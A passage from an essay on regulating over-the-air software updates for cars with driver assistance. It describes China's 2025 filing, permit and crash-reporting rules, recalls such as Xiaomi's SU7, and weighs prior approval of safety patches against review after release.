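In February 2025 China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on updates to cars with driver assistance. The law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall* explains that it divides updates into four groups:

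| Update | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical specifications unchanged | File a record before release |
| Changes those specifications | Obtain a permit and file a record before release |
| Concerns autonomous driving | Obtain a permit |
| Corrects a defect | Follow recall law and stop making and selling the defective cars |

The main specifications now include details of driver assistance, so a change to how a car steers itself on a motorway may need a permit. If correcting a defect changes the specifications, the company also needs a permit before it can resume production. CMS mentions that permit as a condition for building more cars, not for repairing those already on the road.

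Companies must also tell owners what an update will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during installation. They need the owner's confirmation before installing it. This prevents a car from changing its behaviour overnight without the owner's knowledge, but an urgent fix won't reach an owner who ignores the message. Under the EU's rule for home products, by contrast, security updates install automatically by default unless the owner objects.

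Carmakers can still make over-the-air fixes on a large scale under an approval system, as a recall in September 2025 shows. China's market regulator found that the motorway assistance in Xiaomi's SU7 might give too little warning in extreme situations. The recall covered 116,887 cars, and Xiaomi said it was sending out an update that Friday, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s EV Automaker Xiaomi to Fix Assisted Driving Issue* (2025).

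The rules limit how far companies can use ordinary owners to test unfinished software. Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* describes an August 2025 draft that would require companies to file software and test it thoroughly before sending it out. Tesla's 2021 beta, which made cars brake for no reason within a day of reaching owners, would be hard to reconcile with such a rule. But a company could probably still release a tested version in stages, because a canary group can add to earlier tests rather than replace them.

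China is also adding a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers functions, data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*.

The most useful part of the 2025 notice may be its reporting rules. Companies must report a crash involving driver assistance within 48 hours, or within 24 if somebody is hurt or killed. Every quarter they must also report how far their cars drove with the system on and how often it switched itself off because it failed or reached its limits. With those figures, a regulator can compare failure rates before and after an update. Outsiders have no such figures for Waymo's school bus patch.

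### Should a regulator approve the fix first?

Insurance Journal reported that Chinese regulators require approval for updates related to autonomous driving, partly to stop carmakers from using updates to hide defects or avoid liability. This concern is reasonable, because a company could remove a fault overnight, before anyone outside had examined it, and then deny that it had existed. But regulators could prevent this without delaying the fix by requiring the company to file a notice and keep a copy of the old software.

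A stronger reason for prior approval is that an independent reviewer might find a mistake that the company missed. In the thermostat example, the patch still carried 15 units of expected harm after ten days of testing, while the known fault did 2 units of harm a day. Even a reviewer who found every bad patch would have to finish within about a week, or the delay would do more harm than the review could prevent.

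If the maker can switch off the faulty function with a loss of 0.5 units a day, the review could take up to 30 days. Requiring approval is therefore easier to justify when an operating restriction protects people in the meantime. Approval would have been a reasonable condition for Waymo's return to freeways.

The calculation also assumes that the maker would stop a bad patch within three days. If the maker took 60 days to notice or admit the problem, the expected harm from releasing the patch would be 300 units, and a perfect review would justify up to 150 days of delay. Prior approval is thus most valuable when a company is bad at detecting its own failures or has a reason to ignore them, and less valuable when the company runs a careful trial and reports the results honestly.

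Reviewers would miss some bad patches, and a reviewer who caught only half of them would justify only half the delay that a perfect reviewer would. Before release, reviewers would mostly see the company's own test results. In October 2025, an official reviewing Waymo's school bus patch would probably have had no reason to consider what a remote assistant might tell a car the following January. Requiring approval could have delayed a correction to more than 3,000 cars without preventing the January violation.

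Regulators that review an update only after release avoid this delay, but they leave the public exposed if the fix fails. That risk is greatest for rare faults, because months may pass before anyone can tell whether the fix has worked. Review after release works better when the regulator can act quickly on early signs of trouble, as California did when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways within a week of the November incidents.

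California tries to combine the two approaches. Its rules for driverless cars require a company to describe its safety case, an evidence-based argument that the cars are safe enough, and to keep improving it as the system changes. The state also approves changes to the conditions in which a company tests its cars. It dropped a proposal to require a list of every route for heavy driverless trucks after companies objected that this would be too burdensome. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the state will instead rely on the safety case, regular data reports and a new power to request information about incidents.

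For most urgent patches, notifying the regulator at release and promptly checking the early results seems better than waiting for approval. The company should already have most of the records. Sanghi recommends assessing an update's likely effects before release, logging the figures behind each decision to expand the rollout, and writing a report at the end. A regulator could ask for these documents during the rollout, along with failure rates from before and after the update. For the school bus patch, NHTSA could have begun comparing violations per stopped bus within weeks.
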